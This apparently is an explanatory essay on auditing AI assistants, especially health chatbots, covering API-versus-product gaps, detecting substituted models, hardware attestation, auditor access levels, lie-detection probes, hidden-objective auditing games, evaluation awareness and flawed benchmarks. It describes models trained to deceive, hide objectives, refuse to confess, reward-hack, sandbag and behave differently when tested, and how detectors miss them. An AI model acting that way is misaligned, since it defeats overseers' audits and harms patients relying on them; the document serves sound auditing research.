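Trials with people are slow and expensive. The Oxford trial needed almost 1,300 participants to cover ten scenarios. Having another AI model play the patient is cheaper and can cover far more behaviour than a trial. *SIM-UT* (2026), a method for testing triage chatbots in low- and middle-income countries, used simulated users for more than 5,000 conversation turns in several languages. However, the team changed the prompts and evaluation criteria between rounds in response to failures, which is a good way to improve a chatbot but does not produce a stable error rate. In the Oxford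 trial, tests with simulated patients also failed to predict the problems that real participants had.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripting the patient's answers in advance, so that a model can ask about chest pain or blood glucose and get the same reply each time. Scripted answers would make the test easy to repeat and would address OpenAI's objection about single messages, but they would not show what happens when a frightened person ignores the question. An auditor could use scripts for most of the scenarios and recruit people for a few of them, to estimate how much worse the results get when people write the messages themselves.

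### Differences between the API and the product

Most researchers test models through the API because it is fast and cheap, but most people use an app or a website. The product adds instructions that the user doesn't see, and may add web search, memories of earlier chats and safety filters. Its answers can therefore differ from the API's even when the underlying model is the same.

In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared the API with ChatGPT on health questions. They took 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical website and put each to GPT-5.3 three times through the API, three times in ChatGPT and three times in ChatGPT Health. The Health feature activated for only 42 questions, because the other eight were about someone else's health. They also compared the API with ChatGPT for GPT-5.4.

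The largest differences were in form and behaviour. GPT-5.3's answers averaged 268 words through the API, 377 in ChatGPT and 373 in ChatGPT Health. Requests for more information appeared in 54% of API answers, 76% of ChatGPT answers and 91% of ChatGPT Health answers. The Mount Sinai dispute was partly about such follow-up questions, and an API test can give the wrong idea of how often users of the product see them. With GPT-5.4, they were more common through the API (77%) than in ChatGPT (52%), so an auditor cannot apply a standard correction.

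The medical content differed less. Pu and colleagues listed the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals that each answer added to what the patient had mentioned, then divided the number of items that two answers shared by the number that appeared in either. For GPT-5.3, this overlap averaged 0.65 between two answers from the same route and 0.62 between an API answer and a ChatGPT answer. ChatGPT and ChatGPT Health were nearly indistinguishable. The levels of care in the answers, such as self-care or an emergency department visit, did not differ detectably between the API and either product. That is reassuring for someone deciding whether to go to hospital, but the study used so few questions that it could have missed a difference confined to emergencies, and it did not grade whether the advice was right.

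*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) did compare correctness, though not on medical questions. Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues ran nine benchmarks on seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sending each question through the API and the website within seconds of each other. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. If a gap of that size applied to a health assistant with an API error rate of 5%, website users would get wrong answers 8.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues tried to imitate the websites by copying leaked system prompts and changing the settings, but this didn't reliably close the gap. They also couldn't confirm that each website ran exactly the same model as the API they compared it with.

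The API can also make a product look worse than it is. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user expressed conspiratorial or delusional ideas. GPT-4o encouraged the user nearly twice as much through the API as in the ChatGPT interface, and the interface version referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. OpenAI's documentation describes the API versions used in the study as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT.

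### Updates and substituted models

A product can also stop matching its test results after the test. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model twice, two months apart, its behaviour completely reversed. The model's name hadn't changed, so a user or auditor who relied on it would have had no reason to expect this.

A company can also submit a special version of its model for testing. In April 2025, Meta announced that its new Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. Meta mentioned in the announcement that the entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. The experimental version's ranking, though based on real votes, was of little use to anyone choosing a model to download.

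With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, a third company often runs the model and sells access to it. It can save money by running a compressed copy or a smaller model under the same name. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the detection of this as a statistical problem. The auditor runs the genuine model to get reference answers, sends the same prompts to the provider, and asks whether both sets could have come from the same source. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

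MMD² = S(reference, reference) + S(provider, provider) − 2 × S(reference, provider)

where S is the average similarity between two answers drawn from the sources in brackets. One simple measure of similarity is the number of positions at which two answers have the same character.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, yes and no, and similarity is 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. The genuine model says yes 90% of the time and the provider's model 60%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two provider answers with probability 0.52, and one of each with probability 0.58. MMD² is then 0.82 + 0.52 − 1.16 = 0.18. It would be zero if both models behaved identically, but samples vary, so the auditor shuffles the labels many times to see what values chance alone produces. With about ten answers per prompt, the best test detected a typical distortion 77%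 of the time. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in 2024, and 11 of them differed from the versions Meta had released. The cause may have been compression, different settings or a bug, so this doesn't prove the providers were cheating.

A provider can make detection harder by substituting the cheap model for only some requests. If it does this for a tenth of them, MMD² falls to a hundredth of its value under full substitution, and the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines this and other evasions, such as sending recognised benchmark questions to the genuine model. It concludes that tests based only on text struggle to detect subtle substitutions. The probabilities the model assigned to each word would be stronger evidence, but many services don't reveal them.

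These tests also need a trustworthy reference. Nobody outside OpenAI can run a genuine copy of the model behind ChatGPT, so an outside auditor can compare ChatGPT only with itself, on another date or through another means of access.

### Testing the product repeatedly

The most direct remedy is to test the consumer product. An auditor opens ordinary accounts, turns personalisation off and types the questions into the website. Wang and colleagues have released a tool that automates this. They asked at most 150 questions every three hours so that the websites would not block them. At that pace, asking 500 questions five times each takes about 50 hours, which is slow but feasible.

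Such a test proves only that the product gave those answers to those accounts on those days. Other accounts may get different answers, because companies try out changes on some users first and adapt answers to what they know about a person. Pu and colleagues mention a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored health advice to a man's religious identity and did not recommend immediate care for a blood clot in his lung. An account with no history would not reproduce such tailoring. Pu and colleagues want regulators to make developers give researchers large-scale access to the same system that consumers use. The company would then know which requests came from auditors, so the auditor should also send some of the questions from ordinary accounts under other names and compare the answers.

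The auditor has to repeat the test to catch changes caused by updates. If the original audit found an error rate of 5%, the auditor needs about 430 graded answers in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. Detecting a rise to 6% takes about 8,000, which is more than doctors can grade every week.

Comparing texts is much cheaper because no doctor has to grade the answers. The auditor saves a large set of answers from the original audit, asks the product the same questions every week, and uses a test like Gao and colleagues' to check whether the answers have changed. If they have, the auditor pays for new grading to find out whether the advice has become worse, since the company may only have made the answers shorter. The threshold has to be strict, because a daily test with the usual 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year if the product never changed.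 Weekly testing also leaves gaps between tests and can miss a change that affects only rare questions.

### When a finding should expire

An auditor should state when an audit result stops applying. The result could reasonably expire when the company changes the model, the hidden instructions, the search tool or the safety filters, or after a fixed period such as three months, whichever comes first. The company would have to report such changes, and the auditor's weekly comparison would help check whether it did.

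The Mount Sinai study shows how quickly this could happen. According to the researchers' log, ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini in January. OpenAI told Medical Economics that only a limited number of people could use the product. The broader American release began on 23 July, and Pu and colleagues tested Health with GPT-5.3 in August. Most Americans who have the product today probably never had the configuration that produced the 52% figure.

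If an audit expires after every small change, a product that changes weekly will almost never have a valid one, and companies might delay safety fixes to keep their certificate. The auditor could allow a short extension after a minor change if the company reruns a fixed set of emergency questions under supervision, but a short rerun can only rule out large problems. Expiry conditions therefore protect users from stale results, but they don't measure how good the new version is.

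### Attestation

An attestation is a statement, signed by a person or by hardware, that something is true. In the simplest kind, an executive would sign a statement that the company serves the same version that the auditor tested. The signature proves only that someone has accepted responsibility, though it could matter in court if the statement turned out to be false.

Hardware can provide stronger evidence. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, which is designed to keep even the owner of the machine from altering the software inside it unnoticed. It could link an audit to a user's answer as follows:

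1. The auditor tests the assistant and publishes a hash of its files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files.
2. The company loads those files into the sealed area of its servers.
3. The user's app sends the server a random number, so that the server can't reuse an old reply.
4. The processor computes the hash of what it has loaded and signs it, together with the random number, using a key that its manufacturer has certified.
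5. The app checks the signature, compares the hash with the one the auditor published, and sends the question only if they match.

The woman would not have to understand any of this, because her phone could run the check automatically. Apple already uses a similar check for some AI requests, so that an iPhone sends data only to servers that can show they are running publicly listed software.

The proof covers only what the hash covers. If the hash covers the model's weights but not the hidden instructions, filters and search tool, much of the difference that Wang and colleagues measured could remain. Web pages and personal memories change constantly and can't be in the hash. The scheme also relies on a chip held by the company under audit. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from such chips with equipment that cost less than $1,000, although they needed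 physical access to the machine.

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the chip. In a zero-knowledge proof, the company proves that a model with a given fingerprint produced an answer, without revealing the model. These proofs are slow to produce. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) needed up to 15 minutes to produce one for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A company could perhaps prove a random sample of its answers after the fact. This would deter widespread substitution of other models, but it would not tell a user which model produced her answer when she reads it.

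At best, either method shows that the audited system produced an answer, not that the answer is correct. Even an unaltered system may give auditors and patients different answers if it can recognise a test.

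## How much access an auditor needs to detect deception

An auditor can measure how often a system makes honest mistakes by asking it enough questions. Deception is harder to measure, because a company with something to hide, or a model trained to conceal something, may do well on the questions an auditor would ask. The company might give the auditor answers that its product did not produce. The model might tell a woman with a tight chest that she can wait if her message sounds hopeful, but tell her the opposite if she describes the same symptoms neutrally. The auditor's chances of catching either depend partly on how much of the system the company lets them see.

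### Levels of access

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. The broadcasters who tested news answers had this access, as does anyone with an account. A company can give slightly more access by also revealing the probability the model gave to each word. An auditor might want to know, for example, whether the model gave "wait" a probability of 51% or 99% in "You can wait until morning", because the sentence reads the same either way.

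The next level of access is to activations, the numbers that a large language model computes at each of its dozens of layers as it processes a message. Activations can contain information that doesn't appear in the reply. An auditor who also has the weights, the fixed numbers produced by training, can run the model independently, alter it, or train it a little further to see whether a suppressed behaviour returns. White-box access means being able to inspect internals such as activations and weights.

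To learn how the company made its decisions, an auditor needs training data, code, documents and the results of the company's own tests, because the model's internals don't show this. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this outside-the-box access. Brundage and colleagues add governance records and interviews with staff. An employee might mention a dropped test that an auditor couldn't discover from the weights.

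### The argument over black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside audits of the leading models relied mainly on black-box access. A chatbot accepts far more possible messages than anyone could test, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones might cause trouble. Queries can reveal failures, but no finite number of them can rule failures out. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, because language models' explanations often don't match what produced the answers.

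Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to illustrate what access to internals could add. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model slants its answers when users say they are conservative or liberal. A black-box auditor can compare 500 pairs of answers, find no difference, and still not know whether the next pair would differ. A white-box auditor can test whether a classifier can detect the user's politics from the model's activations. If it can't, the model probably lacks the information it would need to slant its answers, although a better classifier might still find it.

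Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. Such access gives concrete evidence about the particular system and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They also wrote that its results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, which is too strong, since the API and the consumer product can behave differently. Their main claim is compatible with Casper and colleagues' claim because black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

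AI companies resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and private data. The worry has some basis. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that people have used even ordinary API access to work out details of a model's design, extract training data and train imitations. Leaked weights would be worse, because whoever had them could misuse the model. In 2021, Google went further and told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

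Casper and colleagues respond to the security worry by arguing that an auditor can study a model without taking it away. The company could run the auditor's analyses on its own servers and return only the results, or let the auditor work in a secure room on its premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, which already bind financial auditors, would cover what the auditor learns. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater security risk than auditors, since competitors regularly recruit them. In practice, companies can still give auditors very little access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, the outside investigators could not query the main model involved.

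Secure arrangements reduce the cost of access, but they don't tell anyone how much an auditor gains from it.

### How Goyal, Cen and Ho measured the value of access

Goyal and colleagues replaced the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do the auditor's job. They trained it on what an auditor would see, such as queries and replies, with the correct verdict on each, and tested it on new cases. They varied the level of access, the number of queries, and the size of the probe, which represented the auditor's computing power, and ran every combination 64 times. To add a level of access, they froze the trained part of the probe, attached a new block to read the new information, and trained only that block and the weights that combined the blocks.

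Researchers can measure how much access an auditor needs to detect deception only where they already know the truth and have full access themselves. The auditors' scores are also lower bounds, because a cleverer auditor might do better with the same resources.

**Fairness gaps.** In the first task, the probe estimated how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. With a moderately large probe, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while more access cut it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, so internals add little. An error rate is also an average over outputs, so an auditor who wants the health assistant's error rate should probably spend the budget on more graded questions before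 asking for activations. For measurements of this kind, Google's remark looks more defensible than its critics allowed.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the classifier's response to a different input. The researchers chose substitutes that reversed the prediction but left the classifier's apparent confidence about the same. The probe had to detect the false responses.

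The metric for this task and the next is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen false response than to a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50, and a perfect detector gives 1.

When the probe saw only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction, it scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or how many queries it had, because a plausible answer doesn't reveal which input produced it. Averaged over the other settings, access to the raw confidence score raised the probe's score by 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, for a total of roughly 0.69. That average includes probes with a single query, which did little better than chance at any level of access. More queries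 helped, up to about 100 per classifier. An auditor with a trusted copy of the weights could rerun each query and compare the results, so the experiment matters most for auditors without one.

The third task, on lies, used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and at least 5,000 transcripts from each. In a typical transcript, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is a city. The model has instructions, hidden from the user, either to answer truthfully or to deceive. One model instructed to deceive replied that Bishkek was a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

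| What the probe had | AUROC | Lies caught if 5% of honest replies raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts, text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 22% |
| 3,000 transcripts, text only | 0.86 | 45% |
| 3,000 transcripts, text and word probabilities | 0.90 | 57% |
| 100 transcripts, plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 63% |
| 3,000 transcripts, plus one hidden layer | 0.98 | 90% |

(The AUROC figures are averages over the four models. The last column is a rough conversion, which assumes that the probe's scores for lies and for honest replies follow two bell curves of equal width.)

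Access to one hidden layer therefore raised the probe's score slightly more than 2,900 extra transcripts did, and the best result needed both. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Results also varied by model, so an access rule based on one model could be wrong for another. From text alone, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, and for Mistral's model more transcripts could make up for missing layers.

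The researchers averaged the layer's activations over the reply and compressed them to 256 numbers before the probe read them. A company might therefore compromise on trade secrets by giving the auditor a short summary of one layer for each reply and keeping the weights. But the company would then be supplying the evidence against itself, and the auditor would need a way to check that the numbers were real. Goyal and colleagues think that several layers of activations are harder to fake than an output, which is a reason to ask for more than one layer.

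The text-only probe received only word frequencies, compressed to 128 numbers, and could not look anything up. Anyone with an atlas would have done better than the probe on the Bishkek example. The experiment is therefore much more informative about lies that an auditor can't check against the facts than about lies that they can.

Even at 0.98, an auditor has many false alarms to recheck if lies are rare. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie and the auditor scans 10,000 replies, a probe configured as in the last row would catch about nine of the ten lies but also flag about 500 honest replies.

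### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

Goyal and colleagues also tested the trained probes on three kinds of lie the probes had not seen. In the first, the model denies knowing something after the user mentions a harmful purpose. In the second, it picks a wrong multiple-choice answer for the same reason. In the third, it gives the opposite of its usual self-description, for example choosing "selfish" when it normally chooses "supportive".

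With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an auditor who accepted false alarms on 5% of honest replies would catch 15% of unfamiliar lies, down from 95% of familiar ones. Individual scores varied widely. The probe for Alibaba's Qwen model scored 0.87 on denials of knowledge, while those for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 on the multiple-choice lies, no better than guessing.

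More access or training data sometimes made the probes less accurate. On the multiple-choice lies, the Llama and Mistral probes did best with word probabilities, and adding hidden layers lowered their scores. Increasing the number of training transcripts from 100 to 3,000 lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028 at every access level that included hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra information tuned the probes too closely to the lies in the training set.

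The difference matters most when the probe finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular reply is a lie, and the probe raises no alarm. The chance drops to about 0.6% if any lie would be of a familiar kind, but only to about 9% if it would be of an unfamiliar kind. The auditor can't tell which case applies from the probe's excellent score on familiar lies. They could hold back several kinds of lie from training and report the probe's score on those, but the deception in a real product might resemble none of them.

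The results on substituted responses may also not carry over to commercial health assistants. The classifiers in the first two tasks took five numbers as input and had three small hidden layers. The researchers could train more than a thousand of them and know the truth about each, which nobody can do with commercial assistants. For the lies, the researchers recorded the activations with the instruction to deceive still in place, so the probe may have partly learned to recognise that instruction. An assistant that misleads patients may have no such instruction.

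A lie detector also looks for a mismatch between a model's answer and the answer it would otherwise give. If the health assistant gives the wrong advice about chest tightness in every conversation, there is no lie to detect, so the detector does not protect the woman.

### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor of a real system may not know what kind of deception to look for, or whether there is any. To simulate this problem, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model in 2025 to pursue a hidden objective and not reveal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high marks in training in ways the developers did not intend. Four teams who didn't know the objective then searched for it, and three found it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to the API did not.

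The game is weak evidence for white-box access, though people often cite it that way. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so we also can't tell from the comparison which of the two mattered.

Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with AI agents. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the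 models not to confess to it.

An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run by submitting ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied texts, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format.

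That tool counts as black-box because it reads only outputs, but a user of a chatbot website can't do the same thing. The auditor would still need the company's permission to send the model raw text.

Tools that read or altered the models' internals did worse. Among models trained on written descriptions of the behaviour, with the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Among models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. One tool, meant to push the model towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3% because models falsely confessed to faults and the agent wasted time on those confessions. On the hardest quarter of the models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

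Goyal and colleagues found that internals helped a great deal with lies, but the task was different. Their probe had thousands of labelled examples and a single question to answer, while the agents here had to work out what to look for. One planted behaviour was cheating on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A tool that reads activations pointed to competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of such evidence.

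Some evidence suggests that newer tools help. *Anthropic's NLA Auditor Experiment*, a second-hand account from the vendor MindStudio, reports that Anthropic trained a model with a single hidden motivation that led it to put chocolate in every recipe and ask for tips. An auditor found the motivation 12–15% of the time with a tool called natural language autoencoders, and less than 3% of the time without it. If these figures are right, the tool made a large difference, but the auditor still usually failed.

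The 58% in AuditBench probably overstates the agent's ability in some ways. Ten guesses is generous, and every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. The planted behaviours also came from narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that develops gradually. However, the agent had no access to training data, unlike the successful team in 2025. It is still unclear whether training data would have helped more than activations.

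Companies already cite auditing games to support their own safety assessments. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview and objected that the games in the report did not clearly represent the actual assessment, and that they had failed to catch a test model of similar capability with a planted problem. An auditor who reports finding no hidden objective should also report how often the same method finds planted ones.

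### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often recognise tests. This recognition is a problem for an audit only if the model's behaviour changes, because the auditor then measures behaviour that users don't get.

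Suppose the health assistant gives wrong advice 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 9% of the time otherwise. The auditor observes

observed rate = a × 1% + (1 − a) × 9%

where a is the share of test questions that the assistant recognises. If it recognises half of them, the auditor reports 5%. The woman at home isn't running a test, so her rate is 9%. If the assistant recognises 80% of the test questions, the auditor reports 2.6% and her rate is still 9%. An assistant that behaves the same everywhere and is wrong 5% of the time would produce the same 5% result as the first one. Asking more questions would only narrow the margin of error around a number that doesn't apply to her.

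The bias can make the product look better or worse than it is. A model that becomes overcautious in tests might send more healthy people to hospital in tests than in ordinary use. It may also mistake some real messages for tests, which would bring the two rates closer together. The auditor can't assume a direction or size for the bias without evidence about the particular model.

One of the behaviours planted in AuditBench's models depends on who is asking. The model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally. The auditing agent rarely found this through ordinary chat, and none of the tools that read or altered the model's internals helped. The agent did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, finding the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on some versions of the model. The invented users kept claiming to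 work at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to try.

A low score on a test of a dangerous ability could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it is hiding it. Redwood Research notes that a misaligned model might deliberately underperform when researchers measure its capacity for covert sabotage. *AuditBench* cites a 2025 auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify the models that were deliberately underperforming.

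Questions drawn from real users' messages should be harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary use than invented ones, which is another reason to prefer them. An auditor with white-box access may also be able to steer the model's internals so that it acts during a test as it would in ordinary use, an approach that Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) worked on. This slightly alters the model being tested, so the auditor has to show that the alteration removed the effect of recognising the test without changing the medical advice.

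## What auditors can do when they cannot check the answers either

An auditor who has realistic questions and full access to the model still has to know which answers are right. Experienced doctors can write reference answers to most questions about chest symptoms, even if they disagree about borderline cases. At the limit of what experts know, the reference answers are often wrong. In mathematics and programming, AI systems are now good enough for these errors to distort published scores.

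### Faulty answer keys

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected set of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of all problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed 12.

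Programming benchmarks have the same problem. In SWE-bench Verified, a model is given a bug report and the code, and it must write a fix that passes hidden tests. Three engineers independently reviewed each of the 500 tasks before it was included. In February 2026, OpenAI had at least six engineers re-examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests or descriptions. In one task, the tests called a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix under any other name failed. In another, the tests required fixes for three bugs, but the description covered only one.

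OpenAI picked tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of its 500 tasks, so a model that solved every sound task and failed every flawed one would have scored at most 84%. The best published score was 80.9%. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that should have been nearly impossible, and in one case its reasoning included details memorized from the release notes of the software it was fixing.

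Errors in an answer key distort a strong system's apparent error rate more than a weak one's. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions, and a system's mistakes never match the key's. A system that is wrong 50% of the time will appear to be wrong about 55% of the time, while one that is wrong 2% of the time will appear to be wrong about 12% of the time. The key can also reverse a ranking. A system that answers all 100 questions correctly scores 90, while one that makes the key's ten mistakes and no others scores 100. If the doctors who grade a health assistant rely on an outdated guideline, an assistant trained on that guideline will get full marks.

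After the February audit, OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, where it estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so they must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the set. Some of these had tests so lax that an incomplete fix was enough. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post based on a check of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. That is compatible with OpenAI's estimate, since a broken task can still be solvable.

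An auditor can find errors in an answer key with little effort by rechecking the items where strong systems disagree with it. But rechecking only the answers marked wrong can only raise a system's score. Some of the answers marked right will be wrong too, so the auditor should also recheck a random sample of those. Both checks require someone who can tell which answers are correct.

### Proofs checked by machine

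In mathematics, a machine can sometimes check an answer that the auditor cannot. Someone, perhaps the AI system itself, writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. The auditor can then trust the result without following the argument, however long it is.

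The auditor still has to read the theorem. Suppose a model claims to have proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its Lean theorem covers only "every even number that is the sum of two primes". The kernel will accept the proof, but the theorem is trivial because it assumes its conclusion. The auditor must also list the assumptions, because Lean lets an author mark a missing step with "sorry" or add an axiom that assumes the hard part. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) therefore counts a certificate as valid only if it has no such gaps and rests only on three standard axioms and any assumptions its author has declared.

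OpenAI provided a large test case on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and the other two relied on that argument (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). It also revised 14 others.

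Three out of 722 can't be used as an error rate because hardly anyone had read the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. The formalised results are probably not a fair sample either, since an attempt to formalise a proof can fail because the proof has a gap. Lean's kernel also can't check whether a result is relevant. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found only seven relevant and one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

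In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion with a million-dollar prize, together with a Lean proof. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*). If so, the theorem probably holds, but the Lean proof does not verify the argument in the paper.

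Very few of the questions ordinary users ask have answers that can be proved. Koomullil distinguishes checking a stated computation, which a machine can do, from checking that a diagnosis is correct, which would require a formal description of the world. A health assistant could prove that a dose is under a stated limit for a patient's stated weight, but not that tightness in the chest is harmless.

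### Consistency and later outcomes

An auditor can find some mistakes without knowing any right answers, by looking for answers that can't all be correct. The auditor asks pairs of questions whose answers should be related in a known way, and counts how often they aren't. For example, if a woman adds to her message that she is sweating and her arm hurts, the advice should not become less urgent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested chess engines, forecasts and legal judgments this way. One AI judge granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to the defendant's record. ChatGPT Health failed in the same way when its crisis banner vanished after a suicidal patient mentioned normal lab results.

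The number of contradictions gives a lower bound on the error rate. If the assistant contradicts itself on 8% of pairs, at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 4% of all the answers are wrong. It doesn't give an upper bound, because consistent answers can also be wrong. For example, an assistant that tells everyone with chest tightness to wait until morning is consistent, but some of those people need emergency care. A company can also train its model to pass known consistency tests, which makes the answers consistent but not necessarily correct.

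An auditor can record the assistant's advice, wait, and find out what happened, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Revealing a bad record can take many outcomes, because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the advice was good. Suppose that 0.3% of patients whom good emergency doctors send home with chest symptoms have a heart attack within a month. If the rate is twice that among comparable people whom the assistant told to wait, the auditor needs to follow about 3,300 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

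The main difficulty is finding comparable groups. People who ask a chatbot may be younger and healthier than people who go to hospital, so a careless assistant could have a lower rate of bad outcomes than a careful doctor. Some users will ignore the advice, and others will never answer the auditor's follow-up message, in some cases because they have died. By the time the results are in, the company will probably have replaced the model. Measuring outcomes works much better for forecasts, where the auditor can check whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It hardly works at all for a summary of a court ruling, because nothing may ever happen that shows the summary was wrong.

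### Checking an answer in steps

An expert who can't judge a whole answer may still be able to judge its parts. The auditor splits the answer into claims and gives each one to a person or system that can compare it with a source. The result is a list of the claims, each marked as supported, contradicted or not mentioned by the sources.

The list is more useful than an average because an average can hide a contradicted claim. Koomullil describes a clinical tool that reports 95% support for a recommendation even though the drug's label contradicts the claim that the patient's kidney function is within the permitted range. He tested a method for blocking such answers on a public question-answering benchmark with planted contradictions. It caught every contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to wrongly block 26.6% to catch them all. Koomullil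 works for a company in this business and revised the test's hypotheses between versions, so an outside replication would be useful. His method also relies on a language model to split the answer into claims and decide what each source supports.

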